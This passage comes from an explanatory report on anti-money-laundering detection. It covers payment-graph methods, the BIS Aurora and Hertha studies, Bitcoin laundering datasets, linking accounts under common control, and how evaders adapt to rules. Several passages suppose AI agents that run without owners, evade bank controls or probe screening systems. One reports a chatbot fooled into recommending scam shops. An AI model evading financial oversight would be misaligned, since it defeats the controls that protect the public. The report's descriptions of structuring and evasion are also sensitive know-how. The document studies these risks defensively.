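- fan-out, in which one account pays several others, as A does;
- fan-in, in which several accounts pay one, as B and C pay D;
- scatter-gather, a fan-out followed by a fan-in, as when A's money reaches D through B and C;
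- a cycle, in which money returns to where it started.

A payroll is also a fan-out and a shop's takings are a fan-in, so finding a shape is only the start of an investigation.

### Four ways to analyse a payment graph

The most direct method is to search for the shapes with software that takes a list of payments and a description of a pattern, then returns every match. Launderers make this hard by varying the details. As Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blazing AML*, a scatter-gather with three intermediaries has six payments, which could happen in 720 orders. Writing a separate template for every order and every number of intermediaries would be impractical.

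The BlazingAML system lets an analyst describe the pattern in steps. In the example, it would start from A's payment to B and find that B pays D. It would then look for every account that both receives money from A and pays D, which gives B and C. The same steps would work if A had used thirty intermediaries.

BlazingAML counts how many patterns each payment belongs to and gives the counts to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to separate laundering from ordinary payments. Ye and colleagues tested it on synthetic data from IBM. On one dataset, the counts raised the F1 score from 0.11 to 0.47. The system flagged 589 of about a million payments and was right about 558 of them, but it missed 1,239 of the 1,797 laundering payments. This trade-off would suit a bank with few reviewers. On the datasets where laundering was rarer, the best F1 scores were about 0.2.

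BlazingAML's main achievement was speed. It handled 300,000 to 400,000 payments a second on the larger datasets, and for some patterns it was hundreds of times faster than IBM's earlier tool. A rival neural-network system had better F1 scores on four of the six datasets but ran at about a fifth of the speed. A bank that wants to stop an agent's payment before the money leaves might reasonably prefer BlazingAML.

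Another method uses the graph to calculate a set of numbers describing each account's surroundings, such as how many others pay it and how much of its money comes from abroad. An ordinary classifier can then use those numbers. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Colladon and Remondi that did this with 33,670 real transactions from an Italian factoring firm, a business that buys other companies' unpaid invoices. The researchers knew which of 288 clients were connected to a money laundering trial, and their model distinguished those clients from the rest very well. Clients with more and larger dealings tended to be riskier. This evidence comes from a small sample at one unusual firm.

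A graph neural network learns which features of an account and its neighbours help predict risk. Each account starts with numbers describing its own payments, and in each round the network mixes these with those of the account's neighbours. After one round, an account's numbers reflect its direct neighbours. After two, they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours, including accounts it never dealt with. The network then turns the numbers into a risk score. During training, it adjusts how it mixes the numbers until its scores match the labelled cases. This can detect patterns nobody described, but high scores are harder to explain to a reviewer.

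The last method, address clustering, is for blockchains, where one person can create any number of addresses. It uses transactions to group addresses that probably have the same owner. A single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer normally needs the secret key to each, so the software treats them all as belonging to one person. If addresses 1 and 2 fund one payment and addresses 2 and 3 fund another, all three go into one cluster. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) used this approach to sort about 46,000 Bitcoin transactions into 25,433 clusters. The method can group strangers' addresses by mistake, because some privacy tools let strangers combine their payments.

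x402 payments each come from one wallet, so this trick does not work on them. Ling and colleagues instead grouped wallets that had received their first money from the same unusual source, or whose addresses ended in the same improbable string of characters. Before they did so, it took 112 wallets to account for more than half of all the payments on Base. Afterwards, it took three operators.

### Project Aurora

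The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has run two experiments on how much a wider view of payments helps. *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added two kinds of laundering. One passed money through many layers of accounts, and the other, called smurfing, split it into sums too small to report.

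The researchers compared a set of fixed rules with four machine-learning models, including a graph neural network. They gave each detector three views of the data: the payments of one institution, one country, and all six countries.

With one institution's data, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, while machine learning found more than twice as many. The graph neural network did best with the broadest data, finding about 80%. Most of the models that learned from labelled cases also produced fewer false positives than rules at a single institution, about 40% fewer with one institution's data and about 75% fewer with national data. Some improved further with cross-border data.

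BIS describes the overall result as up to three times more laundering detected, but that figure combines the benefits of better software and shared data. The software alone more than doubled detection, so a bank that already has modern software should expect a smaller gain from sharing data.

The simulation was also simpler than real banking. Every institution recorded the same information with nothing missing, no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days, and the launderers never changed their methods. BIS called for long trials on real payments, run alongside existing systems. In July 2025, it announced a second phase on the *Project Aurora* web page that aimed to run such trials, but the page gave no results.

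### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, run by the BIS and the Bank of England, is a better test of what sharing adds. It compared banks with the operator of a payment system, the network that carries payments between them, using the same kind of machine learning for both. Banks could see everything about their own customers, including cash and card payments. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account, but for every bank.

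The data was again synthetic, though more realistic. BIS used AI models trained on anonymised bank records to simulate a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. Experts designed 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, and about 1% of accounts were used in one. The detectors were trained on seven of the types and tested on all ten. In the collaborative version, each bank added the operator's risk scores to its own model.

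| Who was looking | Familiar types found | Unfamiliar types found | All types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Collaboration helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more of those in unfamiliar schemes. It helped most with schemes that spread across many accounts at different banks, like the six-account example. For some of these, it doubled the detection score. It was much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts or a lot of cash.

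BIS had every detector flag the riskiest 1% of accounts, so each extra correct flag meant one fewer false flag. Since about 1% of accounts were illicit, roughly 56 of every 100 flags would have been wrong when banks worked alone and 51 when they collaborated. This reduction of about 9% is useful but much smaller than the 80% that Aurora reported for its best arrangement.

The results for unfamiliar schemes matter most for agents, because banks have few confirmed cases of agent misuse to learn from. Using the payment system's data, a model trained on other kinds of laundering found 31% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes. An anomaly detector, which used no past cases, found 5%. Across the tests, 92% to 95% of the anomaly detector's flags were false, so a bank that looked for rogue agents this way would probably waste most of its effort.

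Even the 31% may be too optimistic for agents, because the unfamiliar schemes were not entirely new. One was a "stack", a shape also in the training data, and its warning signs included new accounts and fast-moving money, which the model had seen in other schemes. An ownerless agent that pays for its servers each month would have much less in common with the training cases. Hertha also left out business accounts, cross-border payments and cryptocurrency, which agents are likely to use.

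Aurora and Hertha can show that wider data helps to find the schemes their designers simulated. They cannot show how much real laundering the same software would find, because nobody knows what share of real schemes resembles the simulated ones. They also cannot show how criminals would react once they knew that banks were pooling data.

### What models learned from real Bitcoin payments

Public blockchains let researchers test graph methods on real payments. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elliptic2, a dataset from the blockchain tracing company Elliptic. It covers a year of Bitcoin activity, with 49 million clusters of addresses and 196 million links between them.

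The researchers labelled 121,810 small groups of linked clusters in this graph. They called a group suspicious if it carried money from a known criminal source to a legitimate service, such as an exchange, and licit if both ends were legitimate. About 2% were suspicious. The models had to classify each group without seeing the labels of the clusters at either end.

The best of three methods caught 245 of 291 suspicious groups in a test, and about one in four of its alerts was correct. The researchers then checked the model against an exchange's private records, which is rare in this field. They gave the exchange 52 deposits that the model had flagged. The exchange judged 14 of the 52 account holders to be potentially involved in illicit activity, and it had already tied eight of those to laundering or fraud. Those eight alone are 15% of the flagged accounts, compared with fewer than 0.1%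 of the exchange's customers overall. The exchange did not review a matching set of unflagged deposits, so its staff may have looked harder than usual, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

The model had apparently learned to recognise the shape of laundering, and later work seemed to improve on it greatly. Researchers often score detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing on Elliptic2 would score about 0.02. Bellei and colleagues' best model scored 0.21. Within months, *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (Song, Dhraief and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 0.97, using mainly information about who sent the money and who finally received it.

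Uddin suspected that the newer models had learned to recognise senders rather than laundering. The labels depend on who sent the money, and a few big senders send money to thousands of groups, so the same senders appear in both the training and test data. To check, Uddin built a detector that did no learning and only looked up how often a group's senders had funded suspicious groups in the training data.

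| Detector | Ordinary test | Test on mostly new senders |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the sender's record | 0.95 | Not comparable, since new senders have no record |
| Machine learning with all the data | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning without any data on senders | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The lookup did almost as well as the best models. A model tested on new senders, without data about them, did only modestly better than chance, so it learned little from the shape of the payments. Uddin does not conclude that the models are useless, since recognising what type of business sent some money is a real skill. Uddin also found that the shortcut made hardly any difference on another dataset, Elliptic++, in which the senders are single addresses that seldom recur.

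Other recent work is similarly cautious. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) argues that researchers should re-examine published results on the Elliptic datasets because information from the test data often leaks into training. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) concludes that the structure of unlabelled transactions is not enough to identify laundering reliably.

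This is a problem for finding ownerless agents, because when an agent funds itself through its own sales, investigators have no known criminal source to start from and can use only the pattern of its payments.

### One controller or the same software?

Payment data is better suited to finding accounts under common control than to finding crime, which is a more ambitious goal. In one group of x402 wallets that Ling and colleagues traced, a single funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets starting sums of either $40 or $50. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of its income back to the funder. In another group, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day.

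It would be hard to explain the first group as 337 independent customers. But most clues are much weaker when they appear alone:

| Clue | What one controller might be doing | How unrelated agents could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | Filling all the wallets personally | A wallet company funds its customers' agents from one pool |
| Same supplier of computing power | Renting servers for a whole group of agents | Most agents rent from a few large cloud companies |
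| Synchronised timing | Starting every payment from one program | The agents follow the same schedule or react to the same news |
| Nearly identical purchases | Giving every agent the same instructions | The same AI model makes the same choice for different people |
| Money returning to its source | Paying themselves | A seller gives refunds, or related companies trade with each other |

Ling and colleagues treat the last clue as the most reliable for x402. An honest wallet company may fund thousands of agents, but it has no obvious reason to get the money back from the sellers. They still do not claim that every group with shared funding has one controller.

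Timing is especially easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 unrelated people each set an agent to run a daily task on the hour and choose the hour at random. About two million pairs of agents will start at the same time every day, so a shared start time is no evidence of common control. Twenty accounts that keep paying within two seconds of one another at irregular times would be much more suspicious, unless all twenty were responding to the same price change.

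The problem gets worse when thousands of customers use the same AI model. If the developer updates the model, all the customers' shopping agents might start to prefer a different supplier within hours. A system that detects coordinated changes could wrongly flag this as one person redirecting thousands of accounts. A bank that froze them all would harm thousands of customers because of a software update.

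The fairest comparison is with other agents that run the same software. If two random customers of one provider make the same purchase on 30% of days, a pair would have to match much more often to be suspicious. A bank could make this comparison only if it knew which software each agent used, which is another argument for registering agents.

Agents that run the same software but have different controllers can still be worth finding, because the software may have a fault. But a bank should not treat their owners as conspirators.

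Common control is often innocent. Maria could have one agent that buys images and another that pays invoices. Common control matters mainly when someone presents commonly controlled accounts as independent, as in the fake marketplace, or splits spending among many agents to keep each under a limit. If a bank allowed each new agent to spend $1,000 a month without extra checks, a person with 50 secretly linked agents could spend $50,000 a month.

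### Can payment data show that software runs an account?

Before linking agents, an investigator may need to know which accounts software runs. Researchers have had some success with this on blockchains:

- *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes models trained on 133 addresses run by people and 137 run by bots. The most useful clues were the timing and frequency of payments and the fee settings.
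- For *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025), researchers labelled 200 accounts on the Solana blockchain by hand and trained a model that sorted the rest into about 800,000 bots and 1.36 million people. They checked 194 of these and found six errors. Three were people who had traded very fast for a day, and three were bots that paid slowly but steadily.
- Ling and colleagues measured how much each x402 payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where 0 means the same rate around the clock. Payers of publicly advertised services had a median of 0.79. In the groups of wallets with shared funding, it was only 0.12.

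The 97% accuracy on Solana mostly shows that the model's classifications matched the researchers' own judgement, because nobody knew for certain who ran the accounts. None of these methods separates an AI agent from an ordinary script. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* says that it is hard to define a bot precisely. An agent that buys things whenever its owner asks will follow its owner's daily schedule, so it could easily pass for a person by Ling and colleagues' measure.

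Information from outside the payment record can help link accounts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines an online marketplace where software can post jobs for people. One account posted 20 jobs under three different names, and half of the gaps between posts were 28 seconds or less. Other accounts reused the same template or gave a web address for automatic replies. Two or three such signs together make automation likely, but they do not prove that an AI acted alone, because people can also post through software. A bank would see only the eventual payment to the worker.

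### Pooling data without handing it over

Linking accounts across banks puts customers' privacy at risk. A complete record of who pays whom would show which people see a psychiatrist, give to a mosque or belong to a union. Privacy laws restrict how banks share such data, and some countries do not let it leave their borders. A central pool of the data would also attract thieves. Banks that exchange suspicions have to avoid tipping off the customers concerned or breaking the secrecy of suspicious activity reports.

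Aurora's researchers tested three ways to reduce these risks:

- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A server could work out that two banks' customers had paid the same account without learning whose it was.
- Local differential privacy adds random noise before data leaves the bank. It might turn a payment of $1,360 into $1,412, which hides the details but keeps the overall pattern.
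- Federated learning keeps the data where it is. Each bank trains a copy of a model on its own payments and sends only the adjustments to a central server, which combines them into a better model for everyone.

Encrypting everything was impractical because the encrypted data was too big for computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. So the researchers encrypted only sensitive details, such as account numbers, and added noise to the payment data. They compared four arrangements, using rules at single institutions as the baseline for false positives.

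| Arrangement | What banks share | Launderers found | Cut in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pool | Protected data, within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| International pool | Protected data, across all six countries | About 75% | 80% |
| Hybrid | Protected data within each country, and model adjustments between countries | About 70% | Over 75% |
| No pool | Only model adjustments | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

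Privacy protection seems to have reduced detection surprisingly little, since the international pool found about 75% of launderers, compared with about 80% without any protection. But these figures are rough. According to BIS's summary, the hybrid found almost twice as many launderers as the rules did, which does not match the figures of 70% for the hybrid and 25% for the rules.

Federated learning gives every bank a better detector, but each bank still applies it only to its own customers' payments, which makes it much less useful for finding common control. In the six-account example, Bank 3 might learn that accounts like D are often suspicious, but it could not see that A had funded both of D's payers. Tracing the whole loop requires some form of pooling.

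None of these methods makes data truly anonymous. BIS warns that someone with the decryption key, or with enough outside information, could still identify people. An attacker might also reconstruct some of a bank's data from its model adjustments.

Pooling can also spread one mistake to every bank. Hertha's design reduces this danger because the payment system only supplies a score, and the bank investigates before it acts. The design also depends on banks reporting whether each flag was right, which would help the system stop repeating an error.

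Firms could also ask each other narrow questions instead of pooling their data. AMLP Forum reports a trial in which 13 banks and Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, used privacy-protecting methods on more than 10 million test transactions. One use let participants check intelligence about a suspicious account in real time.

The same approach could work well for registered agents. A bank opening an account for an agent could ask the registration scheme whether the same principal already had more than, say, 20 others. The bank would need only a yes or no, not a name or a list of payments. This would be far more reliable than guessing from start times and shared servers, and banks would then need those clues only for unregistered agents.

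## Keeping up as evasion adapts

Someone who runs secretly linked accounts can change how they operate once banks start freezing the accounts, so a detection method that works this year may find less next year. Regulators have faced this problem since 1970, and their record gives some idea of how quickly they might respond to people who use AI agents to evade controls.

### Rules and evasion since 1970

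American AML law has mostly grown in pairs of moves. Launderers find a way around a rule, and Congress or the Treasury then extends it. Judge and Kashyap describe the main ones:

| Rule | How launderers got around it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1970: banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 | They split deposits into smaller ones | 1986: Congress bans splitting deposits to avoid a report |
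| 1986: banks must build stronger internal controls | They use money transmitters and similar businesses | 1994: these businesses must register with FinCEN, and running an unregistered one becomes a crime |
| 2001: banks must do more to identify customers | They open accounts in the names of shell companies | 2016: banks must identify the people behind certain companies |
| 2013: FinCEN confirms that AML rules cover cryptocurrency | They use exchanges that ignore the rules, and mixing services that hide where coins came from | 2022–2023: the Treasury sanctions mixing services, and several agencies penalise the exchange Binance |

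The responses were slow. Congress took 16 years to ban splitting deposits. FinCEN issued cryptocurrency guidance just four years after bitcoin appeared, but ten more years passed before Binance agreed to settlements worth about $4.4 billion. Judge and Kashyap ask how much crime the authorities could have prevented by enforcing the rules sooner.

Extending the rules to more firms also did not make those firms as strict as banks. FinCEN gave supervision of money transmitters to the IRS, whose checks seem to have been weak outside tax matters. Rules for AI agents could fail in the same way if a government left enforcement to an agency with other priorities.

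Judge and Kashyap argue that launderers will mostly use the weakest link in the system, so authorities should fix the biggest gap first and act early on small gaps that are growing fast. They compare laundering routes using five criteria from Michael Freeman and Moyara Ruehsen: how much money a route can carry, the risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed.

Of the constraints on laundering, AI agents probably change the need for simplicity the most. People avoid complicated schemes partly because people make mistakes and get tired, which is less of a problem with software. Judge and Kashyap also note that launderers tend to stay with methods they know, but an AI system could help them with unfamiliar ones. An agent still cannot lower a bank's fees or raise the amount a small business can plausibly earn.

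### Does the money stop or move?

When criminal money disappears from a route, launderers may have switched to another route (displacement) or laundered less (deterrence). The regulated route looks cleaner in both cases, so officials can easily mistake displacement for deterrence.

In an early test in New York, the Treasury ordered 12 money transmitters in August 1996, and later 23, to report the sender and recipient of every cash-funded transfer to Colombia of $750 or more. According to FinCEN's *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997), the transmitters' business with Colombia fell by about 30%. In the first six months, customs officers seized more than $50 million at the borders, about four times as much as in earlier years.

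Part of the explanation is probably that couriers started to carry cash that the transmitters used to send. But FinCEN says that interdiction activity also increased, so officers may have found more cash because they looked harder. The figures do not show how much of the missing business turned into smuggled cash and how much stopped.

American authorities still use such orders. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* describes one for cash-funded transfers in parts of California and Texas. FinCEN raised the order's reporting threshold from $200 to $1,000 to reduce the burden on honest businesses.

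Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, had a better way to look for displacement. In 2009, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and other Caribbean financial centres tightened their AML rules. The researchers used the Panama Papers and other leaks to count the links that each of about 3,000 American counties had to these places by 2004. If criminals brought their laundering home, the counties with the most links should have gained the most new businesses after 2009, because a small cash business can make illegal income look like sales.

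That is what happened. Before 2009, the number of businesses followed similar trends in counties with many links and counties with few, after adjustments for population, income and unemployment. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of a later version of the study, reports that counties with links to the Caribbean lost 3% of those links and gained about 0.6% more businesses. Nationally, that would be about 47,000 extra firms worth $14 billion.

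The details also fit laundering. The effect was strongest in areas with heavy drug trafficking, and the new firms tended to have few workers and unusually high revenue per worker. Cash purchases of property also rose. Colella and colleagues found no similar effect on the investments of publicly listed companies, which are less likely to launder money.

This is good evidence of displacement, but it is indirect, because the researchers did not identify any particular firm as a front. The national total is also very rough, and the 2024 version put it at about half as much. Some of the new firms may have had nothing to do with laundering. *The Weight of Compliance*, by Agca, Slutzky and Zeume, found that tighter American enforcement made small banks shrink and large ones grow in counties more exposed to laundering, and that small businesses there also grew. Colella and colleagues date that tightening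 to 2012, in the middle of the period they studied.

In CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026), Peri compares closing one laundering channel to "squeezing a balloon". The comparison suggests that the total amount of laundering stays the same, but the study cannot show this because it counted businesses, not laundered money. If a front company costs more to run than an offshore account, some criminals may have laundered less.

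*No Country for Dirty Money?*, a study by Cesare Fracassi, Tarik Roukny and a co-author, comes closer to testing deterrence. The researchers used differences in when FATF evaluated countries to estimate what changed after an evaluation. Countries detected 37% more laundering cases, but there was no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking, crimes that produce money to launder. Trade between countries also fell by 4%, mainly in categories that launderers can exploit, but this could mean either less laundering or a move to other methods.

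### Sanctions on a program

The closest precedent for acting against an ownerless agent may be Tornado Cash, a mixing service that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Nobody could delete the program, so the sanctions could work only by changing what people did with it.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that transactions on Tornado Cash fell by about 72% after the sanctions and stayed low. However, the money held in most of the service's pools later rose above its earlier level. A larger pool hides its users better, so Tornado Cash remained useful to the people who kept using it. The sanctions clearly deterred many users, but the study did not track those who left, so it does not show how many went elsewhere.

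They also found a chokepoint in the firms called builders, which choose the transactions that go into each new block of the blockchain. After a court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2023, some large builders began to leave out its transactions. Just two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Those blocks earned lower fees, so the builders probably weren't including the transactions for the money.

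An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction unchangeable programs that nobody owns, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A government that tried to sanction an ownerless agent might face a similar objection, although it could still sanction anyone who ran or funded it.

### Why evaders learn faster than banks

Laws have to be public, so evaders can read them. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) measured what happens when a rule includes a published threshold. In 2019, FATF recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges check the identity of customers who make transactions of at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries adopted that threshold, the United States and Australia required checks on all customers, and others had no rules yet.

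Nershi collected two months of trades from 2020 and compared the number just below the threshold with the number predicted from the rest of the data. Where the threshold applied, there were two to three times as many trades just below it as expected in dollars and euros, and eight times as many for bitcoin trades in yen. Exchanges that checked everyone and unregulated exchanges had no such excess. After the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study, trades just below it became more common there but not on unregulated exchanges.

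This is strong evidence that customers changed their behaviour because of the rule. It does not show that they were criminals, since many honest people would rather not send a copy of their passport to an exchange. The exchanges also did badly, because the excess lasted throughout the study even though FATF tells them to treat such patterns as a warning sign.

A threshold for AI agents would probably have the same effect. If regulators allowed unregistered agents to spend up to $1,000 a month, they should expect many to spend just under that. Registering every agent would remove the incentive to stay below a limit, but it would inconvenience people whose agents only buy groceries.

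Evaders can also learn from refusals, because the sender of a blocked payment finds out within seconds. A bank may never find out that it let a bad payment through, and investigators rarely tell banks what came of their reports. Agents could widen this gap in feedback because they can make more attempts than a person and record every result.

Banks can reveal less by keeping their exact thresholds private and changing them from time to time. But honest customers need to know why a payment failed. If Maria's bank blocks her agent, it could give the agent a generic refusal and tell Maria the reason separately.

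Banks could learn faster by telling one another about new methods of evasion. Arnold warns that fear of leaks may make them more secretive instead, because a description of a weakness is just as useful to a criminal as to a bank.

### Do arrests still work if software runs the network?

Police often try to break up a criminal network by removing the people everyone else depends on. The effects of the New York order gave some support to this approach. Business with Colombia also fell at transmitters that the order did not cover, which suggested to FinCEN that a few senior brokers controlled much of the money. If each customer had decided separately, many would have gone to a transmitter that did not have to report them.

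Arnold argues that AI agents could make arresting a criminal network's important members much less effective. A drug network may need months to replace such a member, because it has to find someone competent and trustworthy. But if software moves the money and manages the false identities, the network can start another copy of the software immediately, so it might survive the arrest of its leaders.

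Agents might also make fewer of the mistakes that expose evasion networks. Arnold describes how errors in one ship's registration led United Nations investigators to sanctions-evasion networks they had not known about. An agent could fill in the same forms more consistently.

Arnold's paper mixes things that have happened with things that might:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers use AI to write job applications and disguise themselves in video interviews | Documented |
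| North Korea adopted cryptocurrency years before enforcement caught up | Documented |
| AI creates and manages large networks of shell companies | Forecast |
| Groups of agents run most of an evasion scheme | Forecast |
| A network of agents keeps working after its human leaders are gone | Forecast |

Arnold writes in the summary that countries under sanctions are beginning to use AI to probe banks' screening systems, but in the relevant chapter discusses this mainly as something AI could do. Arnold also quotes FATF's 2025 judgement that the evidence on AI in this field was "too nascent to draw conclusions". However, Arnold finished the research in November 2025 and agents have improved a lot since then, so the lack of cases at that time is not very reassuring.

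Newer evidence suggests that fraudsters are adapting to AI, though it does not show them running networks of agents. RUSI reports that criminals set up copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand whose own site had closed. In June 2026, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. Fraudsters who can fool a shopping agent this way do not have to persuade its owner.

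### What a copied agent still needs

Software is easy to copy, as Arnold says, but copying an agent does not copy its money. If a bank freezes an agent's account with $50,000 in it, a new copy of the agent starts without that money. The copy also needs an AI model, a computer to run on and a way to pay. The AI developer may have logs of what the agent did, the cloud company has billing records, and the bank has a record of who opened the account.

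Some schemes also still need people in particular places. Arnold describes an American who helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 companies by making them appear to be in the United States. A court sent her to prison. Better AI could have improved the workers' applications, but it would not by itself have given them a physical presence in the country.

An evader can avoid many of these records by running a downloadable model on their own computer and paying from a self-hosted wallet. Even then, copies of the same agent may choose the same suppliers, word messages alike or repeat the same mistake, so an investigator who understands one copy can search for the rest. A match is only a lead, because legitimate agents built on the same model may behave the same way.

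Defenders can also use AI. In Project Hertha, giving banks the payment system's scores produced a 26% gain on unfamiliar schemes. Arnold cites this gain as evidence that AI beats rules, but it is better evidence for sharing data. Arnold also points out that privacy law limits what banks can train their models on, while criminals can use leaked records. But criminals cannot normally see a bank's verified identities or its customers' full payment histories.

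Arnold also proposes automatic circuit breakers. If software moved money through ten countries in ten seconds, for example, the payment system would freeze the transfers until a person had reviewed them. Evaders could respond by moving money more slowly, but that would give banks more time to notice them.

Extra steps can be expensive for evaders too. Suppose a launderer moves $100,000 through a chain of accounts, and each transfer costs 2% and carries a 3% chance that someone freezes the money. On average, the launderer would have about $95,000 left after one transfer and about $60,000 after ten.

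This works only if somebody charges for the transfers or checks them. The x402 network fees that Ling and colleagues estimated come to about a quarter of a cent per payment, and the facilitators paid them. At that price, an agent could add a hundred transfers for almost nothing unless a stablecoin issuer or another firm was ready to freeze the money along the way.

### When each side has the advantage

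| Condition | Better for evaders | Better for banks and police |
|---|---|---|
| What the evader wants | Small amounts of online services | Large sums of ordinary money, or physical goods |
| Routes for the money | At least one useful route has no checks | Every useful route passes through a firm that checks |
| New accounts | Other people's identities are cheap to buy | Each account needs a person whom the bank has properly verified |
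| The AI model | It runs on the evader's own computer | A developer runs it, keeps logs and can cut off access |
| Learning | Evaders see refusals at once and banks hear nothing | Banks quickly learn which payments were bad |

A launderer who uses agents to turn millions of dollars of drug money into houses faces several of the conditions in the right-hand column. Regulated exchanges remain important here because, as Nershi explains, unregulated ones usually lack the reliable banking connections needed to exchange large amounts of cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An ownerless agent that needs to buy only $40 of server time a month could avoid controls much more easily. The same conditions would matter if an agent began to evade controls on its own.

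Governments could also try to respond faster to new methods of evasion. The New York order is a useful model because the Treasury could impose it without a new law, and each order lasted no more than 60 days unless officials renewed it. A similar order could require some of the companies that relay agents' cryptocurrency payments to identify their largest users. If payments then fell at those companies and rose by a similar amount at the others, officials would have good evidence that agents had switched companies, and they could extend the order to the others before making it permanent.

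## Measuring whether the monitoring works

After more than fifty years of anti-money-laundering law, experts still disagree about whether it works, partly because governments never agreed on a test. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) argues that the international system has lacked specific, measurable targets for reducing crime since it began in 1990. Critics therefore tend to judge the system by the interdiction rate, the share of criminal money that authorities seize, which is very low.

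### Three billion dollars out of three trillion

Pol estimates that criminals make about $3 trillion a year worldwide and that the authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Governments also fine those businesses about $8 billion a year, which is more than they recover from criminals. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes these figures and concludes that governments should scrap the main laws instead of fixing them.

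Pol is more careful than some who quote the numbers, and warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But the paper is not quite consistent, since it says in one place that criminals keep up to 99.95% of their money, which would halve the rate.

An earlier estimate shows how rough the inputs are. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put seizures in money laundering cases at $3.1 billion and the amount laundered in 2009 at $1.6 trillion, which means about 0.2% was seized. The $3.1 billion came from 38 of the 62 countries it analysed, and North America accounted for more than 80% of it. Seizures in the rest of the world may have been small, or the data may have been poor.

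The $1.6 trillion is even less certain. UNODC got it by combining earlier studies, none of which used a method that it considers a gold standard. It was reassured that the result fell between 2% and 5% of world GDP, but that range comes from a 1998 suggestion by the head of the International Monetary Fund. The rate also depends on which money counts:

| Money compared with the $3.1 billion seized | Amount in 2009 | Share seized |
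|---|---|---|
| All proceeds of crime | $2.1 trillion | 0.15% |
| Money laundered, high estimate | $2.3 trillion | 0.13% |
| Money laundered, best estimate | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| Money laundered, low estimate | $1.2 trillion | 0.26% |
| Money laundered by transnational organised crime only | $580 billion | 0.53% |

The figure in the last row is too high, because some of the seized money came from other kinds of crime. The highest estimate that Judge and Kashyap cite is 1.1%, from a 2016 Europol report. So the published rates differ by a factor of about ten or twenty, but under all of them roughly 99% of the money gets through. Better data would probably not make the system look effective on this measure.

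UNODC compares this with drug seizures, where authorities intercept more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, and asks whether money launderers are really that much smarter than traffickers. Launderers may just have an easier job, because a customs officer who finds a kilo of cocaine knows it is illegal, while a bank that finds $50,000 in an account has to work out where it came from.

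Compliance costs are nearly as hard to estimate. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products, that put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. For American banks alone the figure was over $45 billion, or about $135 for every person in the country. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda 2018) estimated the total cost to a European country of ten million people at about €44 million, or €4.40 a person. The gap is too large to be explained by Ferwerda's data being about a decade older, so some of it must come from what each study counts. A bank would check many of its customers anyway to avoid fraud and bad loans, and an accountant could reasonably count that work as an AML cost or leave it out.

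Ferwerda also describes how the British Treasury tried asking firms directly. It sent 1,000 requests and received replies from sixty firms, one of which tried to estimate its costs.

### What seizures leave out

AML can work even when the interdiction rate is low, because the rate doesn't count the crime that AML deters. Suppose criminals in some country launder $100 billion a year and the police seize $1 billion. New rules then deter half of the laundering, and the police seize $400 million of the remaining $50 billion. Laundering has halved, but the interdiction rate has dropped from 1% to 0.8% and the amount seized has dropped by more than half. Judge and Kashyap similarly point out that a very effective system might seize very little.

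The rate also leaves out what criminals spend on avoiding seizure. If a drug dealer pays a professional launderer 10% to move money that could go straight into a bank without AML, then AML has cost the dealer far more than a 1% risk of losing the money would. Nor does the rate count bank reports that help to convict people the police already suspected, though this seems to be the reports' main use. Pol accepts some of this and, in *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), calls interdiction rates an interim proxy for effectiveness, to use until there is something better.

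These are reasons AML could work despite low seizures, not evidence that it does. The evidence on deterrence is limited, and some of the apparent deterrence is money moving to a less regulated route.

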